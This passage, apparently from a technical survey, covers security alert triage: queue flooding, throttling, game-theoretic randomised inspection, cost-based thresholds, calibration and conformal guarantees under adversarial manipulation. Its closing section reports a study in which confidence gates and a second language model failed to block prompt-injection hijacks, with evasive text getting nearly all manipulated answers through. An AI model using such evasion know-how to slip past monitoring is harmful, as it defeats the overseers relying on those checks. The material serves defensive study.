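Queueing events still allows all the usual attacks to be found, but an alert that arrives after 85 hours may be useless. Dropping events keeps the delay to about a minute. Detection fell only slightly when a quarter of the events were missing, probably because most attacks leave several traces, but it fell much more beyond that. Shedding low-value logs hardly reduces detection, but it cannot prevent long delays once the remaining logs exceed capacity. Canale recommends planning for peak traffic, shedding low-value logs first, and dropping events only as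 a last resort, with a note in the alert stream so that analysts know about the gap.

### Choosing defences

Merging alerts is a good first defence because it makes flooding the queue harder without discarding anything. It does little against an attacker who controls many machines, so a team also needs to reserve some capacity that a flood of ordinary alerts cannot use up.

Reserving places for severe alerts provides that capacity but leaves less room for other alerts. Suppose a team reserves 50 of its 200 places, and a genuine but non-severe alert has 120 alerts above it. If 20 of those are severe and move to the reserved places, the genuine alert has 100 above it and 150 places available, so 50 new alerts can push it out, compared with 80 without the reservation. Returning unused reserved places to the ordinary queue later in the day would restore some of the lost room. In one of Canale's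 simulations, about 21 signals a day were rare and severe enough to go straight to analysts. An attacker who can cause severe alerts could still fill the reserved places, so merging should apply to those alerts too.

Strict limits on alerts are riskier. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes a common method, the token bucket. Each alert uses a token, new tokens arrive at a fixed rate, and unused ones accumulate up to a maximum. An alert does not pass if no tokens are left. If one limit covers all alerts, any flood can block a genuine alert. If each rule has its own bucket, the attacker has to flood the rule that the real attack will trigger. With a limit per source, the attacker has to send the flood from the real attack's source or from many sources.

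*Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) combines a token bucket with a map of how the steps of an attack follow from one another. The system uses the map to identify alerts that connect those steps, and keeps them during a flood. This protects only alerts from attacks that the map covers. A simpler precaution is to keep a short record of every blocked alert that staff can search later.

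An alarm on volume takes little effort to add and works alongside any of these. It should track the number of high-scoring entries and the number of sources behind them, and compare each with the same hour on other days. When it goes off, the team can call in extra staff, though Shah and colleagues' results suggest not calling in all of them at once. If the extra staff are not enough, reading a small random sample of the displaced alerts gives each one some chance of being seen.

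## Predictable priorities and randomised inspection

An attacker can also leave the scores, the baseline and the queue alone, and simply choose an attack whose alerts staff rarely read.

### Gaps in a fixed order

Uetz and colleagues propose that staff read down the ranked list until time runs out, so staff follow a fixed order. Suppose that failed logins on ordinary office laptops usually rank around 3,000th in the running example. Staff read only the top 200, so these alerts go unread day after day. *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings* (Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar weakness. If a team inspects only alerts from its most valuable systems, an attacker who learns this can stay on the less valuable ones indefinitely.

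Keeping alert priorities secret gives only limited protection. Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, argue that attackers can often estimate how much damage an attack would do, which alerts it would cause and how many alerts staff can handle. They can infer the team's priorities from these estimates, or obtain the same software. A better ranking changes which alerts go unreviewed but does not remove the weakness, because some alerts always rank last. To remove it, the team has to give low-ranked alerts some chance of being reviewed by a person.

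### A game with two attacks

Suppose an organisation faces two types of attack, each with its own type of alert, and can inspect only one type of alert a day. An attack whose alert is not inspected causes a loss of 10 if it is type A and 5 if it is type B. The attacker knows the inspection policy and chooses the attack that does more damage on average. If the defender inspects A with probability p, the expected loss is 10(1 − p) from attack A and 5p from attack B. These losses are equal when p is two-thirds.

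| Policy | Loss if the attacker chooses A | Loss if the attacker chooses B | Loss against an attacker who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always inspect A | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Always inspect B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Inspect A half the time | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Inspect A two-thirds of the time | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

If defenders always inspect A because it does more damage, the attacker switches to B. Inspecting A two-thirds of the time and B the rest makes both attacks equally attractive and cuts the expected loss by a third with the same staff. The probabilities have to reflect the losses, since choosing by coin flip is no better than always inspecting A.

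The day's draw has to stay secret until the attacker has acted. An attacker who knew it would always choose the other type, and the expected loss would rise to 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 10, or 6.67. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that a random policy cannot beat the best fixed one if the attacker sees the draw first. A team can avoid this by making the draw after the alerts have arrived.

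Analysts also have to recognise the attacks they inspect. If they recognise 80%, the defender should inspect A 75% of the time, and the loss is 4. If they recognise only half, the defender should inspect A every day, and randomising does not reduce the loss.

Random inspection can also deter attacks. If each attack costs the attacker 4, B is still worthwhile against a defender who always inspects A, because it brings in 5. Against the two-thirds policy, each attack brings in only 3.33 on average, so a rational attacker would not attack. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), a study of database auditing, includes such deterrence in its model.

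Randomising protects against attackers who study the defence, but it can do worse when the attacker does not adapt. If the attacker chose A half the time regardless of the policy, always inspecting A would lose 2.5 on average, compared with 3.33 for the random policy. The random policy does better only if more than two-thirds of attacks are on B.

### Early models of alert inspection

Real teams have many types of alert and cannot predict how many of each will arrive. In the model by Laszka and colleagues, the defender picks a ranking of the alert types at random, then inspects all alerts of the first type, then the second, and so on until the budget runs out. The defender sets the probability of each ranking to minimise the loss from an attacker who knows those probabilities.

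Finding the best probabilities is hard because even seven alert types can be ranked in 5,040 ways. Laszka and colleagues start with a few rankings and keep adding ones that improve the result. With seven types, this took less than 17 seconds, and the loss was nearly as low as with a method that considers every ranking, which took more than nine minutes.

The study also used access logs from a hospital, where the attack is an employee looking at a patient's record without a good reason. The logs covered five weekdays and produced 863,989 alerts, for example when the employee and the patient shared a surname or lived within a quarter of a mile of each other. The test used three departments and 12 patients. For one of the patients, improper access would trigger only the alert about living nearby, so a fixed order that put this type last would leave the record almost unprotected. But the study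 compared the quick method with the exact one and did not measure how much either improves on a fixed order.

Schlenker and colleagues developed their model in consultation with US Air Force experts. The Air Force's systems generate millions of alerts a day, and thousands remain after automatic filtering. The model groups alerts by system and severity and assigns them at random to analysts who differ in speed and skill. The analysts must be able to complete each day's assignments. An analyst who needs 40% of a shift for each alert can finish only two per shift, so no random schedule can give that analyst an average of 2.5.

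In 30 randomly generated games with four alert types, the model's average loss was 7.52, compared with 9.09 for inspecting the highest-priority alerts first and 9.65 for assigning alerts at random without regard to the losses. The simpler methods tended to overprotect some systems and neglect others. The losses were random numbers, so the 17% improvement over the priority order is not an estimate of the improvement the Air Force would see.

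### The model of Tong and colleagues

Both 2017 models cover a single period and fix the policy before any alerts arrive. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019; conference version 2020) let the attacker and defender react to the current queue over many periods.

| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses | How many alerts of each type to inspect | Which attacks to launch |
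| Budget | A limit on the total cost of inspections | A limit on the total cost of attacks |
| Sees | The number of uninspected alerts of each type | The same numbers, which alerts its attacks caused, past inspections and the defender's policy |
| Cannot see | Which alerts are genuine | The defender's current random choice |
| Aims for | The lowest expected loss | The highest expected loss |

The defender also knows the attacker's budget, the cost of each attack and the alerts it tends to cause.

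In each period, normal activity first produces false positives. The attacker sees them and launches attacks, which add genuine alerts to the queue. The defender then decides how many alerts of each type to inspect and picks them at random within the type. An attack fails if an analyst opens any of its alerts. If there are N alerts of a type, S of them come from the attack and the defender inspects x, the probability of missing all S is

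C(N − S, x) / C(N, x)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. With 100 alerts of one type and 20 inspections, the defender misses an attack that caused one alert 80% of the time, and an attack that caused four about 40% of the time. For an attack that causes several types of alert, the model multiplies the probabilities for each type.

Every missed attack a costs the defender L(a), and later losses count slightly less than immediate ones:

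total loss = Σ 0.95ᵏ × (sum of L(a) over the attacks missed in period k)

The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The defender's best policy is therefore the one with the lowest loss against the strongest possible attacker.

### How the two sides learn

There are far too many policies to list, so Tong and colleagues use a double-oracle method, which builds a short list for each side. An oracle is a procedure that finds one side's best response to the other's current mix of policies. The method calculates the best mix from each list, runs both oracles against those mixes, adds the policies they find to the lists and repeats. It stops when neither side can improve noticeably.

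In the two-attack game, the defender's list might start with "always inspect A" and the attacker's with "attack with A". The attacker's oracle finds that B does better against a defender who always inspects A, so it adds B to the attacker's list. The defender's oracle then adds "always inspect B" to the defender's list. With both options on both lists, the defender's best mix is to inspect A two-thirds of the time, and no further response improves on it.

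In the full game, each oracle uses reinforcement learning. One neural network proposes an action, and a second estimates its long-term value. The defender's network divides the inspection budget among the alert types according to the current queue. In the experiments, the lists stopped improving after fewer than 15 rounds. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no useful guarantee of reaching the best policy, because the number of possible policies is infinite.

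### Network intrusion

Tong and colleagues based their first test on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of staged attacks on a network with ten desktop computers. They ran the traffic through Suricata, a free intrusion detector that gives each type of alert a priority. Alert types that never occurred as false positives went straight to inspection, which left seven types for the game. To imitate a larger network, they multiplied the number of false positives by 100, to about 91,800 every half hour. The defender could inspect 500, 1,000 or 1,500 alerts.

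Suricata's priorities are easy to exploit. In the data, the two alert types with top priority produce about 48,100 false positives every half hour, so a team that follows the priorities never gets to the other alerts. The table shows how many alerts each attack causes and the loss if the team misses it.

| Attack | Top-priority alerts | Other alerts | Loss if missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 58 | 108 | 6.0 |
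| Denial of service | 24 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Infiltration | 82 | 2,184 | 1.4 |
| Password guessing | 0 | 1,230 | 3.6 |
| Heartbleed (theft of data from a server's memory) | 0 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Web attack | 0 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Port scan | 0 | 488 | 1.4 |

Four of the seven attacks cause no top-priority alerts and would always succeed. One of them, password guessing, causes so many alerts of one type that about 30 random inspections of that type would find it 99% of the time.

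Even uniform inspection, which divides the budget equally among the alert types, closes much of this gap. With 1,000 inspections, it would check about 143 alerts of the type that the web attack causes and find the attack about 43% of the time. In the experiments, uniform inspection did significantly better than Suricata's priorities, and the learned policy did about 50% better than uniform inspection, measured by expected loss. Part of the learned policy's advantage probably came from adjusting to the queue, since inspections are more likely to find an attack when the queue holds few other alerts of the same type.

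When the defender assumed an attack budget of 120 but the true budget was 60 or 180, the policy's loss was only about 5% higher than with a correct estimate. The policy also outperformed both alternatives against two simpler attackers, one that spread its budget evenly and one that always chose the most damaging attacks within its budget.

### Card fraud

The second test used a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions, just under 500 of them fraudulent. Tong and colleagues sorted the frauds into six types and trained a detector that caught more than 90% of the frauds. They again excluded the alert types that were never false positives, along with the frauds that triggered them, which left three alert types and three fraud types. The detector raised about 96 false positives every half hour, and the defender could inspect 10, 20 or 30 alerts. A missed fraud cost between €94 and €160, depending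 on its type.

The learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the three alternatives: uniform inspection, the 2017 method of Laszka and colleagues, and the method from *Get Your Workload in Order*. The last of these also limits how much of the budget each alert type can use. The two older methods sometimes did worse than uniform inspection because they ignore the current queue. A wrong estimate of the attacker's budget increased the loss by less than 10%, and by less than 3% if the estimate was slightly too low.

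The method from *Get Your Workload in Order* beat the learned policy in one case, against the attacker who always chose the most damaging fraud within budget. Its loss was 7% to 13% lower there, depending on the inspection budget. But an attacker who planned more carefully could make that method's results about 20% worse. A bank that mostly faces unsophisticated fraudsters might therefore prefer the older method, as long as it can tell when they start to adapt.

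### Later work

In *SAC-AP*, Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022) trained both sides of the same game with a different learning method, which rewards the networks for varying their choices during training so that they explore more policies. In the intrusion test, this method reduced the defender's loss by a further 21% with 500 inspections, 17% with 1,000 and 5% with 1,500. The fraud results were similar, and the largest reduction, 30%, came when the defender had overestimated the attacker's budget.

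Tong and colleagues' policies were therefore probably some way from optimal, especially when inspections were scarce. But Chavali and colleagues used the same datasets and assumptions, so their results do not show how either method would perform in a real organisation. Ndichu and colleagues list other learning-based methods for ordering alerts that researchers have tested only in simulation.

### Unknown attacks and changing alert volumes

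A policy trained on seven attacks may assign almost no inspections to an alert type that none of them causes. If a new attack causes only that type, its alerts would go unread, much as they would under a fixed order. The team can set a minimum share of inspections for every type, but this leaves fewer for the known attacks.

Spreading that minimum equally over all alerts would do little to catch attacks. If the team in the running example read 180 alerts by rank and 20 at random from the rest, each of the rest would have a 0.2% chance of being read. An attack that produced 50 low-ranked alerts would have about a 10% chance of being discovered. Such a sample is more useful for estimating how many genuine alerts go unread. To catch attacks, the team needs to concentrate its random inspections on alert types that have few alerts or could hide serious damage.

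The models also assume that the defender knows how many false positives to expect. In the hospital data, the daily count of one alert type ranged from 3,064 to 5,002 within a week. If the defender made just enough inspections each day to cover every alert of that type on the quietest day, they would cover only 61% on the busiest. An attacker can cause a similar drop in coverage by flooding a type with harmless alerts. Tong and colleagues' policy responds to the current queue, but they tested only the effect of errors in the assumed attacker budget and left errors in the other inputs to future work.

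### How much the attacker knows

Few intruders can see an organisation's alert queue and inspection policy. Tong and colleagues assume an attacker who can see both as a worst case, since someone who knows less cannot do more damage against the same policy. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) goes further in one of its models, where the attacker knows exactly which machines the defender has protected, so randomising would not help.

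Planning for the worst case can waste effort on ordinary attackers. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, instead assume that attackers usually choose the better option but make mistakes. The probability that the attacker chooses option a is proportional to

e^(λU(a))

where U(a) is the attacker's expected gain and λ measures how carefully the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and a very large λ gives the perfect attacker of the other models. Across simulated scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker, this approach improved the defender's results by 46% to 175%. The study concerns decoy computers, not alert queues, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

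Tong and colleagues also used the same learning method to train the defender and the strongest attacker in their experiments, and a more capable attacker might find gaps that this one missed. A team could test its policy against attackers trained in several other ways before relying on it.

### Defending a random choice

After a successful attack, managers will ask why nobody opened the alert. Saying that it wasn't randomly selected can sound negligent, while saying that it had low priority sounds reasonable, even if analysts working in priority order would have missed the same attack every time.

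Kantor and Roberts (2025) interviewed and surveyed security directors at stadiums and arenas for *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*. Some directors feared that they could not justify having used random methods if an attacker got through. More than half of the experts surveyed considered random extra bag checks important, and most considered them feasible, but only 17% had used them.

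Kantor and Roberts suggest showing managers how many threats each option would miss. In their example, thorough screening takes ten seconds and finds 95% of forbidden items, while quick screening takes six seconds and finds 75%. If the crowd allows only eight seconds per person, the venue can screen a random half of visitors thoroughly and the rest quickly. It then misses 15% of items, compared with 25% if it screens everyone quickly. A security team could make the same argument for mixing thorough and brief investigations of alerts. It would need to measure its own detection rates first, because rates from laboratory tests are often too optimistic.

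Managers should approve the probabilities before an attack happens, and the system should record every draw and the probability used. A reviewer can then check whether the team followed the policy, and judge the policy by all its results instead of one missed attack. Alerts that are almost never false positives should always be inspected, as in Tong and colleagues' tests, so that nobody has to explain missing an obvious attack because of a random draw.

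Software should make the random selections, because people tend to fall into patterns. One director described a system in which lanes were meant to be chosen at random but were often taken in turn. Choosing every tenth person is also predictable, because an attacker's accomplices can count people and work out who will be chosen next.

Purely random selection also leaves gaps. If an employer rechecks a random 10% of its staff each year, about 35% will still be unchecked after ten years. If a team inspects a random tenth of its alert types each day, about 4% will go uninspected for a whole month. The team could instead shuffle the list of types and work through all of them before shuffling again, but an attacker who tracks the inspections could predict the last few in each round.

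## Setting and calibrating the threshold

Random inspection gives a low-ranked alert some chance of reaching a person, but for most alerts the threshold determines whether anyone reads them. A team can calculate the threshold by weighing the effort of reading an alert against the harm of missing an attack, as long as the triage model's probabilities are accurate.

### The cost rule

Suppose reading an alert costs c and missing a genuine one costs L. An unread alert with probability p of being genuine costs pL on average, so reading it pays when pL exceeds c. The threshold is therefore

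t = c / L

With c = $50 and L = $10,000, the threshold is 0.005. An alert with a 1 in 200 chance of being genuine is just worth reading, because reading 200 such alerts costs as much as the one attack they would reveal on average. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) derives an equivalent rule, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), from the costs of the two errors. A false positive wastes c, so C_FP = c. A missed attack costs L − c more than reading the alert would have, so C_FN = L − c and the threshold is c / L.

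L is the loss that reading the alert prevents. If analysts recognise only 80% of the attacks they look at, reading an alert about a real attack prevents $8,000 on average, and the threshold rises to 0.00625. The bank may also annoy honest customers by holding up their payments while analysts read the alerts. *FraudFox* (2026), a system for screening online orders, includes this friction among its costs. If friction costs $25 per honest customer and analysts recognise every attack, reading pays when pL > 50 + 25(1 − p), and the threshold is about 0.0075.

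Each case can have its own threshold because the loss differs from case to case, as in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020). If a review costs $50, the threshold is 0.1 for a $500 transfer and 0.001 for a $50,000 one. For very small payments, no probability of fraud is high enough to justify a review. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) examines payments made by AI agents, where the median payment is $0.007. A $1 review costs 143 times that amount, so a person can sensibly review only an agent with a suspicious history, not its individual payments.

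### When staff cannot read that many

Suppose 400 alerts a day in the running example have at least a 0.005 probability of being genuine, and 18.6 of them are genuine on average. The staff can read only 200, so they stop at a probability of about 0.02, after finding 16 genuine alerts. The 200 or so unread alerts contain the other 2.6. Reading them would cost about $10,000 and prevent losses of $26,000, so the staff shortage costs the organisation about $16,000 a day.

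The higher threshold also shows what more staff would be worth. The last alert the analysts read has an expected loss of 0.02 × $10,000, or $200. Reading one more alert would save almost $200 and cost $50.

When potential losses differ between alerts, a team that can't review them all should rank them by expected loss rather than by probability. A 2% chance of losing $100,000 is a larger expected loss than a 10% chance of losing $10,000. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, argue that banks lose money by predicting fraud first and allocating investigators afterwards, because the predictions don't account for how many cases the investigators can handle. The researchers instead train a model to rank cases directly by expected profit when investigators' capacity is limited and uncertain.

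A team can also choose between a probability cutoff and a fixed share of the highest scores. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, compares the two and makes both stricter as the queue grows. With a good scoring model, the cutoff did better on average in every scenario. When the simulated bank had half its usual analysts, the measure of fraud losses was 0.314 with the cutoff and 0.399 with the fixed share. The fixed share did better only when the scores saturated, or bunched together at the extremes, so that a cutoff could no longer separate them.

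### Calibration and how to measure it

The cost rule needs a score of 0.005 to mean one chance in 200. A model is calibrated if, among all alerts with a score of p, a share p is genuine:

P(genuine | score = p) = p

Calibration and ranking quality are different properties. Halving every probability from a calibrated model leaves the order of the alerts unchanged but makes the probabilities too low by a factor of two. A model that gives every alert in the running example a probability of 0.002 is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank them. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) therefore measures the two separately.

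The expected calibration error groups alerts into bins by score. With n_b of the N alerts in bin b, it is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share genuine in b − average score in b|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a genuine alert and 0 for a false positive:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that the Brier score reflects ranking as well as calibration.

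Expected calibration error and the Brier score can both hide large errors when attacks are rare. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.04 to the 196 alerts that reach analysts, although 8% of them are genuine, and gives correct probabilities to all the others. The expected calibration error is only 0.0008, because the other 9,804 alerts make up most of the average. The Brier score barely distinguishes a useful model from a useless one. A model that gives every alert a probability of 0.002 scores 0.0020, while one that gives correct probabilities for the two groups scores 0.0019.

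Checking calibration near the threshold is more informative but takes many alerts. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 alerts a 0.005 probability of being genuine, about five should be genuine, but chance alone could make the number two or nine.

Probabilities also depend on how common attacks were in the data used to calibrate the model. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, point out that a score of 0.9 from a model calibrated on equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests means only about 0.9% when one request in 1,000 is an attack. The correction multiplies the odds:

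real odds = stated odds × (attacks / harmless cases)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying those odds by 1/999 gives about 0.009. In the running example, the cost rule's threshold of 0.005 corresponds to a score of about 0.71 from such a model. A team that applied 0.005 to the uncorrected scores would have to read far more alerts than the rule requires.

### Thresholds based on harmless alerts

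A team that does not trust its probabilities can still control the false positive rate. It collects the scores of n harmless alerts that it did not use for training, and chooses an acceptable rate a. Counting from the lowest score, it sets the threshold at the score with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Only alerts with higher scores go to a person. This method is called split conformal prediction.

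With 999 scores and a rate of 1.8%, the threshold is the 982nd lowest score, which leaves 17 scores above it. A new harmless alert is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places in the order, and 18 of those are above the threshold, so its chance of reaching a person is 1.8%. This depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds for any scoring model. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) contrasts this method with the usual practice, in which a team often learns its threshold's false alarm rate only after deployment.

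A very low rate requires many harmless scores. For a rate of 0.1%, the team needs at least 999, because with fewer, the rank would exceed n.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of harmless alerts that the team might have collected. With 999 scores, chance could put the real rate anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.7%, or between 107 and 270 false positives a day in the running example. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), which concerns automatic control systems, uses a stricter version that replaces a with

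a − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky set. With 20,000 scores and δ at 5%, a team that wants to stay below 1.8% would have to aim for about 0.9%.

Undiscovered attacks among the alerts assumed to be harmless push the threshold too high. If 10 of the 17 highest scores came from such attacks, the false positive rate would drop to about 0.8%, and more genuine alerts would go unread. The shorter queue might look like an improvement. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that detection can fall substantially even when nobody planted the bad data.

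A guaranteed percentage may also sound better than it is. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes a system that names the attack technique behind an alert or leaves that to a person. Its guarantee limits wrong automatic answers as a share of all attack alerts. If the system answered only a fifth of them automatically, a limit of 5% would allow a quarter of those answers to be wrong. Similarly, a guarantee that genuine alerts are wrongly closed in at most 0.1% of all cases would allow ten such closures a day in the running example, which is half of the genuine alerts.

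### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold can become wrong while the ranking stays almost perfect. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of a public dataset and tested it on the next eleven. Its AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, never fell below 0.9986. But the false positive rate, which Canale had set the threshold to keep at 0.1%, reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. The model also caught only 70% to 96% of malware from families absent from the training data, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. The unfamiliar families grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware.

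Such a shift can happen within days. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) identifies ships by small peculiarities in their radio signals. A threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 20.9% when the researchers reused it at least ten days later, although the ranking was intact. Resetting the threshold on the first quarter of the new signals from known ships lowered the rate to 5.3%. When the researchers used only the first tenth, the new threshold was too strict, and detection fell from 89% to 71%.

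Canale also fixed the fusion methods' thresholds after three simulated worlds and tested them on seven others. The methods found almost as many attacks as with ideal thresholds, and false positives averaged between 8.7 and 11 a day. Each of the tuned or rarity-weighted methods exceeded the budget of ten a day in two to four of the seven worlds. If a threshold meets the budget only on average, false positives will often exceed it. If they arrived independently, a team that could tolerate more than ten on only one day in 20 would have to aim for an average of about six a day.

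Frequent recalibration fixes ordinary drift but, like a rolling baseline, gives an attacker another way to move the threshold. Defenders therefore need to monitor the actual alert rate. With the threshold rule that Bridges and colleagues proposed, an excess of alerts also shows that the model no longer fits the data and needs retraining.

### Alerts an attacker has shaped

The conformal guarantee requires old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Harmless alerts from the same few weeks roughly meet this condition, but *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that an alert changed by an attacker does not. Even when the condition holds, a threshold based on harmless alerts does not limit missed attacks.

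A team can apply the same method to past attacks, so that at most 5% of similar attacks fall below the threshold. This works only if new attacks resemble the old ones. Kisielewicz and colleagues sorted web attacks into seven families and left out one at a time when they trained and calibrated their models. One of the models, ModernBERT, closed 1.2% of attacks from the families it was trained on. When they left out path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the permitted folder, it closed 65% of those attacks, even though nobody had optimised them against the model.

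An attacker can also raise the false positive rate above the level the threshold was set to allow. When the researchers lengthened harmless requests with meaningless parameters, a model called Clef flagged 97% of them for review, at a threshold meant to flag 5%.

Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested a detector that returns a list of possible labels for each network connection and is meant to guarantee that the list contains the right one 95% of the time. When Li randomly altered features that an attacker controls, such as packet counts and durations, the share of lists with the right label fell to 85%, 39% and 9% on three public datasets.

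Li also proves a formula for the loss. In terms of alerts, if an attacker can lower the score S of a genuine alert by up to G, the additional share of genuine alerts that fall below the threshold t is

P(t ≤ S < t + G)

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found a similar pattern when a language model saw other models favour a different answer. The guarantee failed most often for cases just above the threshold, and recalibrating each model separately did not restore it.

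### The price of a safety margin

A team can lower the threshold in advance by the amount an attacker could lower the score. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a convenient scale for this. An alert with p = 0.05 has log-odds of −2.94. If an attacker lowers them by 2.5, to −5.44, the score falls to 0.0043, which is below the threshold of 0.005. Nobody reads the alert, although its expected loss is still $500.

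To tolerate a push of m, the team subtracts m from the threshold's log-odds, which divides its odds by eᵐ. For m = 2.5, the odds shrink by a factor of 12 and the threshold falls to about 0.0004.

| Push in log-odds | Threshold needed to tolerate it | Highest original score that it could hide at a threshold of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0018 | 0.013 |
| 2.5 | 0.0004 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.43 |

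Suppose that 600 alerts a day in the running example score between 0.0004 and 0.005, and that an average of 0.8 a day would be genuine without any manipulation. Reading all 600 would cost $30,000 and prevent losses of $8,000. The margin would be worth its cost only if reading these alerts also caught at least 2.2 manipulated alerts a day, about a tenth of all genuine alerts. A team that can read 200 alerts a day would need more staff to read them all.

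The margin is cheaper if it applies only where an attacker could have lowered the score. If that is a fifth of the 600 alerts, the extra reading costs $6,000 a day, and catching about one manipulated alert every two days would justify it. Restricting the fields that can lower a score also helps, because the margin can be smaller if attackers can't lower scores as far.

A team can also save the margin for periods or systems where an attack would do the most damage. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) shows that a fixed threshold strict enough for the most dangerous periods causes many false alarms at other times. Adjusting the threshold to the possible damage substantially reduces these false alarms, even against an attacker who picks the best moment to strike.

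According to the survey *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), a lower threshold forces attackers who want to stay hidden to use weaker attacks. The margin may therefore reduce losses even from undetected attacks, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

### Estimating the attacker's push

The size of the margin depends on how far an attacker can move the score, which a team can test on its own model. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) describes such a test for software that decides whether an image is real. The researchers make small changes to fake images to raise their scores, then set a "security threshold" on the altered images. This threshold is at least as strict as one set on unaltered fakes, but it holds only for the kind of attack they tried.

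The attack used for calibration does not have to match the real one exactly. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that the share of correct results changes steadily with the strength of the calibration attack. With a suitable strength, the share stayed close to the target over a range of real attack strengths.

Recalibration cannot restore information that an attack has destroyed. When Li calibrated on altered traffic, the lists again contained the right label about 95% of the time. On one dataset, however, they averaged 4.2 of the five possible labels, and a triage system that uncertain would send almost everything to a person. Even then, an attacker who could see the model's scores and choose the best of 20 changes lowered the share of lists containing the right label to between 76% and 88%.

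Li's other defence removes every field the attacker can change and any field calculated from one, such as a rate based on a packet count. None of 180 attack attempts then altered the model's input. Removing these fields lowered accuracy without an attack from over 99% to between 86% and 92%. With all the fields in use, the attack had reduced accuracy to between 5% and 12%. These tests altered rows in a dataset, and some of the changes might be impossible with real network packets.

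### Calibration attacks and certified limits

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied attacks that change a model's confidence but not the label it predicts. They made image classifiers too confident, not confident enough, or confident mainly when wrong. Such attacks can raise the expected calibration error to as much as 1 − q/K for a model with accuracy q and K classes, which is 0.55 for two classes and 90% accuracy. The defences they tested, including two of their own, had significant limitations.

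Calibration attacks suit alert triage because the threshold is far below 0.5. Lowering an alert's probability from 0.05 to 0.0043 drops it from the queue, but the more likely label is "harmless" at both values, so a test that counted only changed labels would miss the attack. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends these attacks to models that analyse graphs, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that the confidence that language models state in words is also vulnerable.

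Robust conformal methods replace the estimate of how far the score can be pushed with a proven limit. If no permitted change to the input can move the score by more than M, shifting the threshold by M extends the guarantee to altered inputs. Proving a limit small enough to be useful is difficult. According to *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), an influential 2022 method that averages scores over random noise often needs such a large shift that its answers become too vague.

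Newer methods need less computation. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, so the largest possible change in output is easy to calculate. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs just one randomly altered copy of each input, but it guarantees only the average rate of correct results, so an attack can still make some correct results wrong.

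Researchers have also certified calibration itself. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* calculates the worst Brier score that limited changes could cause. *CalCErt* (2026) does something similar for each confidence range in medical image classifiers, so a user could see whether the range near the threshold is reliable. All these proofs cover only small numerical changes, so they have the same drawback for alerts as SARD's guarantee.

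### Confidence gates

*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a confidence gate stops answers that an attacker has changed by adding misleading text. The experiments used news articles and film reviews, not security alerts.

On news data, the researchers set a gate to stop the least confident 5% of normal answers. It missed between 36% and 73% of manipulated answers on three language models, even though a random manipulated answer was less confident than a random normal one at least 92% of the time.

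The gate failed because the models were almost certain of most normal answers. To stop only 5% of those, it had to accept any answer with a confidence above roughly 0.62 to 0.72, and many manipulated answers were above that. A gate that stopped 10% of normal answers still let through 22% to 45% of the manipulated ones. When the misleading text was written to get past such a gate, 95% to 100% of the manipulated answers got through. Asking a second language model did not help, because the same text misled it too.

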